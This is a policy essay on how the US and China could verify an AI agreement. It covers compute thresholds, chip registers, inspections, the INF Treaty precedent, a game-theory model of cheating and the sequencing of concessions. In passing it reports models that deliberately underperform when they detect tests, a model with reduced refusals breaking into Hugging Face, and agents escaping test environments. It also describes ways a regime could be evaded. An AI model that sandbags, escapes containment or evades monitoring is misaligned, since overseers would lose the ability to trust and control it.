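Each government would need to trust the other less if it could see what the other's developers were doing. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Perhaps nobody could, since a foreign government has no obvious way to tell whether an officer or a program chose a target. Rules about training large models are easier to check, because training needs thousands of chips, which take up space and draw a lot of power.

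### What an inspector would have to establish

An inspector checking compliance with most of the rules in Amodei's plan would want to know how much compute a developer used and for what, whether it ran the required tests, and whether its safeguards stayed in place afterwards.

The amount of compute is by far the easiest of these to observe. Finding out what the chips did requires access to the data centre, because the building looks the same from outside whatever they compute. Tests are even harder to observe, because testing a finished model may take only a few hours on a few chips, and a fabricated report looks much like a real one. Safeguards can change the day after an inspector leaves. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had its refusals reduced, and measuring its training compute would not have revealed that.

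*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. An inspector has to confirm that developers described their work honestly, that the work followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no large data centre is missing from the list. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so strength in the other three adds little.

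### How much compute a forbidden run needs

An inspector who has counted the chips at a site can estimate how long a developer there would need to train a model that reaches the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, reaching the threshold takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. A developer would need 29 days with 10,000 chips and more than nine months with 1,000.

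The same calculation shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The proposed limits in this table come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight plans.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two proposed agreements | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW |
| 10²⁶ | California's law | 100,000 | 100 MW |
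| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in a draft American–Chinese agreement | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| 10²² | Start of monitoring in the same draft | 10 | 10 kW |

Training a model of a given ability also takes less compute over time. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed every year. After three years, a model that once took 10,000 chips for 29 days would take 1,250 chips for the same time. Its training would use 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the European threshold, although the model would be just as dangerous. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but each time they did, they would have to monitor many more sites, including smaller ones. Faster chips have a similar effect, because fewer of them can do the same work.

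A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could complete the 10²⁵ run in 29 days if communication between them caused little delay, and each would draw only about 1 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

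Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit on compute or capability to hold indefinitely. They think verification could cover the most advanced models long enough for others to understand them and prepare defences. That aim is modest, but it suits Amodei's plan, in which he asks for a year or two.

### Finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Governments can use some on their own, some require the host country to admit inspectors, and some depend on rules about how companies design chips. The table below adds later proposals, and its ratings are judgments based on the studies in this section.

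| Method | What it reveals | What the host must allow | Intrusiveness | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Nothing | Low | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Access to utilities' data | Low to moderate | Usable now |
| Chip registers | Who owns chips, and where | Declarations by owners | Low | Could start within a year |
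| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Contact with the chip | Low | Possible with existing technology |
| On-site inspections | Number of chips and how they are connected | Visits, some at short notice | High | Usable now |
| Monitoring built into chips | What each chip computed | Use of approved chips and software | Moderate, if secrets stay encrypted | Partial versions, not secure enough |
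| Devices on data-centre networks | Whether declared work fits the traffic | Installation and later checks | Moderate | Research |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether declared training and tests took place | Code, data and models at a secure site | High, unless both sides trust the site | Research |
| Resident evaluators | Tests, safeguards and internal use | Daily access to staff and systems | Very high | Working inside American companies, not between rivals |
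| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever employees know | Legal protection and private meetings | Moderate | Usable now, reliability unknown |

Satellites can find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but need cooling towers of a kind that normally serve much larger buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. They therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide the site. The evidence for that figure is thin, since it comes from one piece of software that recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but they do not publish their results.

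Electricity records have a similar limit. Nearly constant power use, day and night, distinguishes a data centre from an office but not from a smelter or paper mill. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one, but there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

A register of chips would be more useful, since it doesn't depend on the size of the building. Every owner would report its chips and their location, and a sale would be valid only once the register showed the new owner. Production is easy to monitor because only a handful of companies make the processors, the fast memory and the chipmaking machines. But China also makes AI chips, so a complete register would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

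Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI's data, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, covers 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner but located only 15% of the total at particular large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A developer that controlled all of those and could use them together could complete the 10²⁵ run in about seven hours, though they almost certainly belong to many owners. A register would still have to begin with a search for old chips.

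Remote checks could then show whether a registered chip has moved. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds comes from a chip no more than 400 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive, since it reveals nothing about what the chip is doing. The method's reliability depends on the security of the secret key the chip uses to identify itself.

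Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that a register could be ready in less than a year and location checks in two to four years. They had low confidence in these figures, which assumed political will like that in the United States after the September 2001 attacks. No such political will has appeared, and the American and Chinese governments still have no shared register.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

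Most research on this problem starts from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a transcript of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the records matched the transcript. They would also track the supply of chips, so that any chip could be sampled.

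The sample can be small. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. Sampling from the register cannot detect unregistered chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes data-centre inspections as already deployable, though they require many people and do not provide continuous monitoring. The highest of Brundage's four levels of AI auditing, which adds surprise visits and involves destroying sample chips to examine them, is not yet feasible.

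Scher and Thiergart propose wiring a data centre so that its chips are in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently work together on a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code. The approach would have worked better a few years ago, because developers now do part of their training by having a model produce and grade many answers, which looks more like serving customers.

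Chips could also produce a signed record of each job they run. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. The feature is probably too weak for an agreement between rivals. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in such security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. China would also have to trust Nvidia's security features, and the United States would have to trust those in Chinese chips. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

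A separate device avoids some of these problems, because engineers from both countries could design it together and fit it to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that sits where a data centre's cables connect to the outside world. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint, for everything that passes through. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, but any change to the data produces a different hash. If inspectors later ask what the data centre was doing, the operator has to show that the declared work matches the recorded hashes.

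Estimates of how long such devices would take vary widely. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin School, think simple ones might take only several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for a more ambitious device, a tamper-proof processor that could also shut a chip down. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring traffic between individual chips, which would reveal the most, would require redesigned networking equipment and perhaps millions of devices.

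For the system as a whole, Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. That effort has arguably not begun. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in research grants for one leading approach in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work announced in 2025. This funding totals at most $14.1 million, which would buy fewer than 500 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

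### Repeating the work and asking the staff

Inspectors can check a developer's account of a training run by repeating randomly chosen segments and seeing whether they get nearly the same result. Repeating 3% of the 290,000-chip-day run would take about 8,700 chip-days, or 29 days on 300 chips. That is a manageable amount of computing, but small differences between machines can change the results slightly, and researchers are still working on how to recognise code or data designed to mislead the check.

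The same equipment could repeat a safety test on the declared model, which would be much better evidence than the developer's report. Inspectors would still have to establish that the model they tested is the one customers and employees use. Some models also perform worse on purpose when they recognise a test, and no verification device solves that problem.

Employees may know about all of this, including whether someone recently switched off a safeguard. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for an early Gemini model, so a large project would be hard to keep secret. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from American financial regulation in which three whistleblowers exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Inspectors could also regularly interview staff in person,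 so that a company could not quietly cut an employee off from them.

This might not work well in a closed state. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation by the government would need a safe country to flee to, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft American–Chinese agreement in the table of thresholds, considers treating such reports as grounds for asylum. The method may also become less effective everywhere as AI models do more of the research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

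A resident evaluator is the best check on safeguards and on the waiting period that Amodei wants before a new model helps to build its successor. To check the waiting period, inspectors must know which model did which research, and they can learn almost nothing about that by counting chips. The waiting period would slow development more directly than any other part of his plan, but checking it requires the most intrusive method.

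### Inspection and secrets

An inspection thorough enough to rule out a forbidden training run could also reveal how the permitted ones work. A developer can prove that it ran a test by opening one set of records, but to prove that it never exceeded a limit, it has to account for everything its chips did. The records needed for that include the methods used to make the model and its weights, which would give a rival the finished product. The same data centres may also serve an army or an intelligence agency. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report by Harack and colleagues, observes that a scheme suitable for road-traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

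Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which both countries would build and guard together. A check would go roughly like this:

1. A device at the developer's data centre records fingerprints of its work.
2. The inspectors choose a piece of that work at random.
3. The developer sends the real code and data to the neutral centre in encrypted form, and the centre confirms that they match the fingerprints.
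4. A program that both sides have examined checks the work against the rules.
5. Only a short answer leaves the building, such as "compliant" or "not compliant".

The inspectors could keep their test questions secret in the same way, so that developers could not train a model to pass them. The conflict would remain, because each government would still worry that the other had hidden something in the building or the monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, identical devices in both countries, publishing their design, and taking random ones apart. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which is cheap to arrange before construction but expensive afterwards. They list designing a secure neutral centre as a problem that still needs research.

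### How the INF Treaty handled it

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this conflict in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors from the other side visited the sites to confirm the numbers, watched the destruction, and came back to check that the sites had closed. They could also make short-notice visits to listed sites, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Once inspectors in the country named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there.

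The hardest case was a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. It had built the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still built the SS-25, which was legal but had a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates around the clock. They were not allowed to enter the assembly halls, but they measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, X-rayed some of the cargo, and could look inside a few missile canisters each year. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

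Reciprocity restrained both sides, because any inspection right the United States demanded in Votkinsk would also apply to Soviet inspectors in Utah. The Reagan administration had asked for inspections almost anywhere at any time. When the Soviet Union began to accept intrusive inspection in 1987, American officials worried about having Soviet inspectors in their own defence plants and intelligence sites, and settled for less.

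According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors under such treaties relied mainly on counting, visual checks and tape measures, with sensors for subtler violations and precautions against espionage. An inspector with a tape measure can recognise a banned missile without learning how its guidance system works. Counting chips is similar, and a device that fingerprints traffic at the edge of a data centre resembles the gate at Votkinsk. Unlike a missile, which is many metres long and has to leave the factory by road or rail, a copy of a model can be sent out over a cable.

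The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. American intelligence had detected the missile, but no inspectors were in place to check. An AI agreement would need inspections for as long as its limits lasted, and each country would need the right to keep monitoring the other from outside. The draft American–Chinese agreement provides for both. Each country would run its own verification, and a joint body would have to pass on what it learned without filtering it.

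### Evaluators in the other country's laboratories

An embedded evaluator would be new in China even if the evaluator were Chinese. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services. But the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

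Foreign evaluators would also face legal danger. Since July 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered any documents or data that concern national security, which could include most of what an evaluator needs to see. Earlier that year, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. To work freely, foreign evaluators would need a written guarantee of immunity, such as the INF inspectors had, and their Chinese colleagues would need protection too.

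Under pressure, China has let American inspectors examine confidential company records. For more than a decade it refused to let the American audit regulator inspect the accountants of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They saw complete audit files and found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. However, five large state-owned companies had announced shortly before the agreement that they would leave the New York exchange. Audit files are also much less sensitive than model weights, and access to American investors was worth a great deal to the companies that stayed.

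Americans would probably resist Chinese evaluators just as strongly. Anthropic does not show the architecture of its models even to METR's resident staff, and American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying those models on an industrial scale. The United States has also been wary of international inspectors. When the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate insisted that no samples from American sites go to foreign laboratories, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security. China could reasonably ask for the same exceptions, and if both governments used them freely, inspectors could verify very little.

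China and the United States are therefore unlikely to give each other's evaluators free access in the next few years. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Both countries might accept an evaluator from Singapore or Switzerland for narrow tasks, such as confirming that a test took place, while the neutral data centre handled anything secret. Evaluators could have deeper access in their own countries, as American ones already do, but each government would then have to decide how far to believe the other's evaluators.

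### Trials that would show whether it works

Some ways of checking compliance can be tested without an agreement with China. A country with a reliable list of its own data centres, such as Japan, could keep the list secret and ask analysts to find the sites from satellite images and public records. The share of sites they found at each size would replace an estimate now based on four small sites. The United States could require location checks on chips it licenses for export to the Gulf or Malaysia, and send people to confirm the locations of a random sample. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using export controls in this way, as practice for wider agreements.

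The monitoring devices need a tougher trial. Two companies, one American and one British, could install them in a working data centre, where a team of experts would try to carry out undeclared training runs of known size. A second team would try to find the runs using only the devices' records. The organisers should publish how many runs the second team missed, how often it raised a false alarm and how long it took to find each run. A method that needs more than 29 days would detect the run of 10²⁵ operations only after it had finished. If the devices failed against a friendly team with a limited budget, they could not be expected to work against a government.

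American and Chinese officials could begin with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, because its weights are public and testing it would reveal neither side's secrets. Each country's institute would run the same safety tests on its own computers, and they would compare scores. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the two governments had planned talks in Shenzhen on sharing test methods, but the emergency channel for AI incidents that they discussed in September was still not operating in mid-November. If the scores agreed, the institutes could repeat the exercise in a small neutral data centre with an old model whose weights had never been published. The developer's security staff would then try to find out whether anything except the test result had left the building.

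## What each side would have to give, and in what order

An inspector who found a forbidden training run could not make the United States or China stop it. No court has power over both countries, so the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed racing. Under this arrangement, known as reciprocity, each government would hold back only as long as the other did. A government considering cheating would have to weigh a temporary advantage against the loss of the agreement.

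### When holding back pays better than cheating

Game theorists describe this choice with a repeated game. In each period, two governments decide whether to hold back or race. Each receives a payoff of R if both hold back and a lower payoff, P, if both race openly. A government that races in secret while the other holds back receives T, which is higher than R. The other side discovers the cheating after L periods (the detection lag), and both race from then on.

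Later payoffs count for less. A payoff one period away is worth d times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1. A low d can mean that a government is impatient, or that it expects the agreement to collapse soon for some other reason.

Until discovery, the cheating government gains T − R in every period. After discovery, it loses R − P in every period. If we add up the weights of all periods, a fraction dᴸ of the total falls after discovery and the remaining 1 − dᴸ falls before it. Holding back is therefore at least as good as cheating if dᴸ × (R − P) is at least (1 − dᴸ) × (T − R), which simplifies to:

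dᴸ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The agreement can break down if cheating takes longer to detect or brings a larger gain.

If R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, holding back for ever is worth 30 in total. If T = 5, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, detection within six periods is enough to deter cheating. Cheating is worth about 28.7 if the other side finds out after six periods and 30.9 if it finds out after seven. If T = 10, the right side rises to 7/9, or about 0.78, and detection must come within two periods.

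| Assumption changed | R | P | T | d | Longest lag that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 6 periods |
| Cheating brings a bigger prize | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 2 periods |
| The agreement looks less durable | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 3 periods |
| The agreement looks more durable | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 13 periods |
| Open racing looks disastrous | 3 | −5 | 5 | 0.9 | 15 periods |

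The numbers are invented and a period could be a month or a quarter, so the table can't be used to estimate how many months inspectors would have. It does show that beliefs matter as much as inspection. If both governments thought an open race would probably end in catastrophe, they could tolerate much slower detection. If each also thought racing in secret was too dangerous for itself, T would fall below R. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game, and neither side would want to cheat.

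### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is the possibility of a decisive advantage. The model assumes that a government loses its gains once the other side discovers the cheating, but a country that secretly built a much stronger AI might keep them. Suppose it still received 2 per period after discovery instead of 1. In the first example, the other side would then have to detect the cheating within three periods instead of six. If the country received 3 or more, it would benefit from cheating even if it were discovered after one period, so inspectors would have to catch the violation before it succeeded.

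The two countries also start from different positions. The United States leads and might expect to do fairly well in an open race. If its P were 2, it would hold back only if it expected China to detect a violation within three periods. China would remain in second place under mutual restraint, so it might value that restraint at only 2. It would then hold back only if it expected the United States to detect a violation within two periods. Chinese commentators reason this way about nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes three-way talks with Washington and Moscow as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than theirs.

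False alarms would be a problem for any penalty as harsh as a permanent return to racing. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 5% of periods, and each report ended the agreement, the agreement would have only a 54% chance of lasting 12 periods. A milder response, such as suspending the limits for one month, would make the agreement more likely to survive mistakes. It would also deter cheating less, so detection would have to be faster.

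A third country or company could race while the United States and China both held back, and its progress would make restraint less valuable to each of them. The governments could also mistake a company's violation for one by the state, as could easily have happened when Chinese foam factories used CFC-11.

A fixed end date would also give governments a reason to cheat, which is a particular problem for Amodei's plan because he wants to gain only a year or two. Suppose an agreement expired after 24 months and detection took six. A government that started cheating in month 19 would not be caught until the agreement was over. Each side would expect this of the other, so each would have a reason to cheat even earlier. The governments could reduce the problem by leaving the end date open, or by renewing the agreement long before it runs out.

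### What each side could offer, and take back

In the model, a government can withdraw only its restraint. The real bargain could include other things, some of which are much easier to take back than others.

| Offer | Who could make it | What the giver could take back |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | United States | Future sales, but not the chips already delivered |
| Rented computing power outside China | United States and host countries | Nearly everything, at once |
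| Rare earths and other critical minerals | China | Future shipments |
| Market access for the other side's AI models | Both | Future sales and contracts |
| Safety methods | Both | Nothing, once the other side knows them |
| Incident reports | Both | Future reports, but not what earlier ones revealed |
| Limits on training | Both | The limit, but not the time lost |
| Inspection | Both | Future visits, but not what inspectors have learned |

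Washington could offer Chinese companies rented time on good chips at inspected data centres outside China, and end it if Beijing broke a limit. An American cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, but Washington can't take back chips that have already reached China. Foreign inspectors would also find it easier to visit a data centre in Malaysia than one in China. However, new restrictions that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November are meant to curtail this kind of remote access, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

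Being able to buy chips outright may also be worth less to China than Americans assume. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says they have ordered few because they want to develop their own. He thinks they are many years behind. Washington would therefore give up little by offering older chips, but it would probably not get many concessions in return.

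The strongest concession China could offer in return is access to its minerals. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Beijing suspended some restrictions on rare-earth exports in its trade truce with the United States, but only until January 2027. Washington complains that supplies have still not flowed as promised. A concession with an expiry date suits two governments that distrust each other, because the one making it can let it lapse without breaking a promise, but it also puts the whole bargain at risk every few months.

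Safety methods are the one offer that a government can never take back but might not want to. If an American company teaches a Chinese one how to stop AI agents from escaping a test environment, Americans are safer too. Sharing some methods requires more care, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons can itself contain dangerous information, and a better way of controlling a model may make it more useful to an army.

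### Export controls as pressure and as an obstacle

Washington announced the November restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The meeting still went ahead, and in its official account China called for more coordination on AI safety without mentioning chips. So export controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, but nobody has tested whether China would accept a burdensome limit while the controls remain in place.

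The best argument for keeping the controls during negotiations is that they reduce what China could gain by cheating. A secret training run needs a lot of chips, and a country short of them has fewer to spare. If the controls lowered China's T from 5 to 4 and changed nothing else in the first example, the longest tolerable detection lag would rise from six periods to ten. Bessent adds a reason that does not depend on any agreement, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

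Chip controls also give Washington something to trade, as missiles did in the Cold War. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe and offered at the same time to negotiate about them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the missiles began to arrive, and returned in 1985. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, it gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The pressure arguably produced the agreement, but the process took eight years, and the United States gave up the missiles it had used as pressure. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls, so it is unclear what China would get in return for slowing down.

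This is the strongest part of China's case. Suppose that, in the model, the controls lower China's payoff by 1 per period whatever it does. R falls to 2, P to 0 and T to 4, but the right side of the formula is still 0.5. The controls therefore have no effect on whether China would keep an agreement, because complying would not end them. If they applied only when China was racing or the other side had caught it cheating, P alone would fall to 0, and the tolerable lag would rise from six periods to eight.

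Chinese officials do not expect it to. On 1 December the commerce ministry called the rules on remote computing and advanced semiconductors an attempt to suppress China's AI development. It also objected to sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets and to planned limits on American investment, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026). Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing quoted in the same newspaper in November, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. His description fits what Trump and Bessent have said in public.

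The controls could also weaken verification. Trump concedes that if the United States refuses to sell chips to China, China will make its own. A register could cover those chips only with Beijing's help.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, believes that Beijing badly wants to stop the escalation of new controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, she advises it to negotiate with the friendlier parts of Trump's administration and not to cut off rare earths. If she is right, China might value a promise of no new controls even if the present ones stayed. Washington could make that promise for six months at a time, in return for a concession of similar size. This seems a more realistic first trade than lifting the controls or demanding that China slow down for nothing in return.

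### What the two governments have agreed since 2024

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had said it wanted anything else, so the promise required little of either, and not much cooperation followed. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent described a "protocol" aimed particularly at keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

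China and the United States held the first round of their AI dialogue in the United States in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, closely matches this account but uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

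The wording matched but gave little detail. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The Straits Times describes the channel more cautiously, as an agreement in principle to explore a way of sharing information about serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was still no public information by mid-November about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese official who received a warning might therefore not know whether to call a minister or a company.

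The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen goes further than the nuclear one because it covers conventional operations. Its exact scope is unclear, since Bessent applied it first to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, only to "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on military systems. An oral understanding that only one side has described is a weak basis for accusing anyone of a violation.

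The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. It is uncertain whether the round took place then and what it produced. On 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they did, they have begun to move from incident reports to shared tests, though exchanging practices is still far from accepting each other's results.

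Bessent and He lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. This makes it easier to exchange a safety concession for a commercial one, but it also means that tariff disputes could disrupt the AI dialogue, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested in May that the governments discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That is sensible for talks on incident reports, but it would not work for talks on limiting training, which have to cover how many chips each side may use.

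Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists AI and other new technologies as one of the summit's three main themes, alongside deregulation and energy. The summit will treat AI mainly as a source of growth, and the American hosts do not want the G20 to regulate it. A White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Any progress on safety in Miami is therefore more likely to come from the presidents' meeting than from the summit's declaration.

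### Which step should come first

The obvious order for the steps now under discussion is incident reports first, then shared tests, then matched limits on training. Thomas Schelling explained the advantage of starting with small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two parties who cannot trust each other with one large exchange can divide it into many small ones. Neither loses much if the other cheats early, and each has a reason to behave well because the later exchanges depend on it.

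Sharing incident reports is a good start because neither side has to slow down or admit an inspector. A warning about escaped agents helps the receiver at once, and officials get practice in deciding which incidents are serious. But because sharing reports requires so little of either side, it is little evidence of whether a government would accept a real sacrifice.

Shared tests are a bigger concession, since a government may learn that its own company's model fails. But many limits depend on them. Before the two countries could agree to stop training any model that could break into a power grid unaided, for example, they would have to agree on how to measure that ability. A limit on compute doesn't require such a test, so negotiators could work on it at the same time as the shared tests.

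Matched limits are the hardest step, partly because the two sides would disagree about what "matched" means. Beijing would prefer that both accept the same maximum size for a training run, because that limit would restrict American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up. Washington would prefer that both wait 90 days after each new model, which might keep the gap between them about the same.

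Countries have accepted unequal limits before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. In return, those two countries promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan kept its battleships within the ratio for more than a decade, but many of its officers resented the limit, and in 1934 the government announced that it would leave the treaty. If China accepted second place in AI for a time, it would probably want compensation too, and it might leave the arrangement once it believed it could do better alone.

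Starting with small steps may be too slow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than seven weeks later. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972 or begin regular inspections inside each other's territory until 1988. If each of the three steps on AI took a year, matched limits would arrive around the end of 2029, while Amodei worries about a dangerous swarm of agents within 12 months.

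People who share that worry might put limits first. A short pause by both countries would address the danger directly, and it might be possible to monitor the largest data centres well enough to check compliance for a few months. However, a pause would require the greatest sacrifice when each side knew least about the other's honesty. If one side suspected cheating, the two countries would have no tested channel for resolving the dispute.

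If the United States sold advanced chips first, in the hope that China would then accept limits, it would give up something it could not recover in exchange for a promise. A single package would avoid the question of who goes first, but one dispute about Taiwan or rare earths could delay the whole package, including the incident reports.

The best compromise is probably to negotiate all three steps now and bring them into force one after another. Engineers need years to develop the devices that would check a training limit, and they can start before diplomats finish the hotline. Each government could also write down in advance what it would accept as proof that a step had worked. Otherwise an American president who never wanted limits could always say China had not yet earned them, and Beijing could say the United States had not yet earned inspections.

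### What would earn the next step

The incident channel will provide little evidence of a government's sincerity until that government has used it to report serious incidents. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is sincere about reporting them. They expect a sincere government to report 80% of serious incidents, and an insincere one to report only the 40% that are least embarrassing. Each serious incident that China reports then doubles the odds that it is sincere, and four in a row would raise the Americans' estimate from 20% to 80%. Discovering one concealed incident would cut the odds to a third of their previous value. Trivial reports should not change the estimate at all, because both kinds of government would send them.

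Both governments could make this calculation, but only about incidents that they knew of from some other source, such as a victim's network records.

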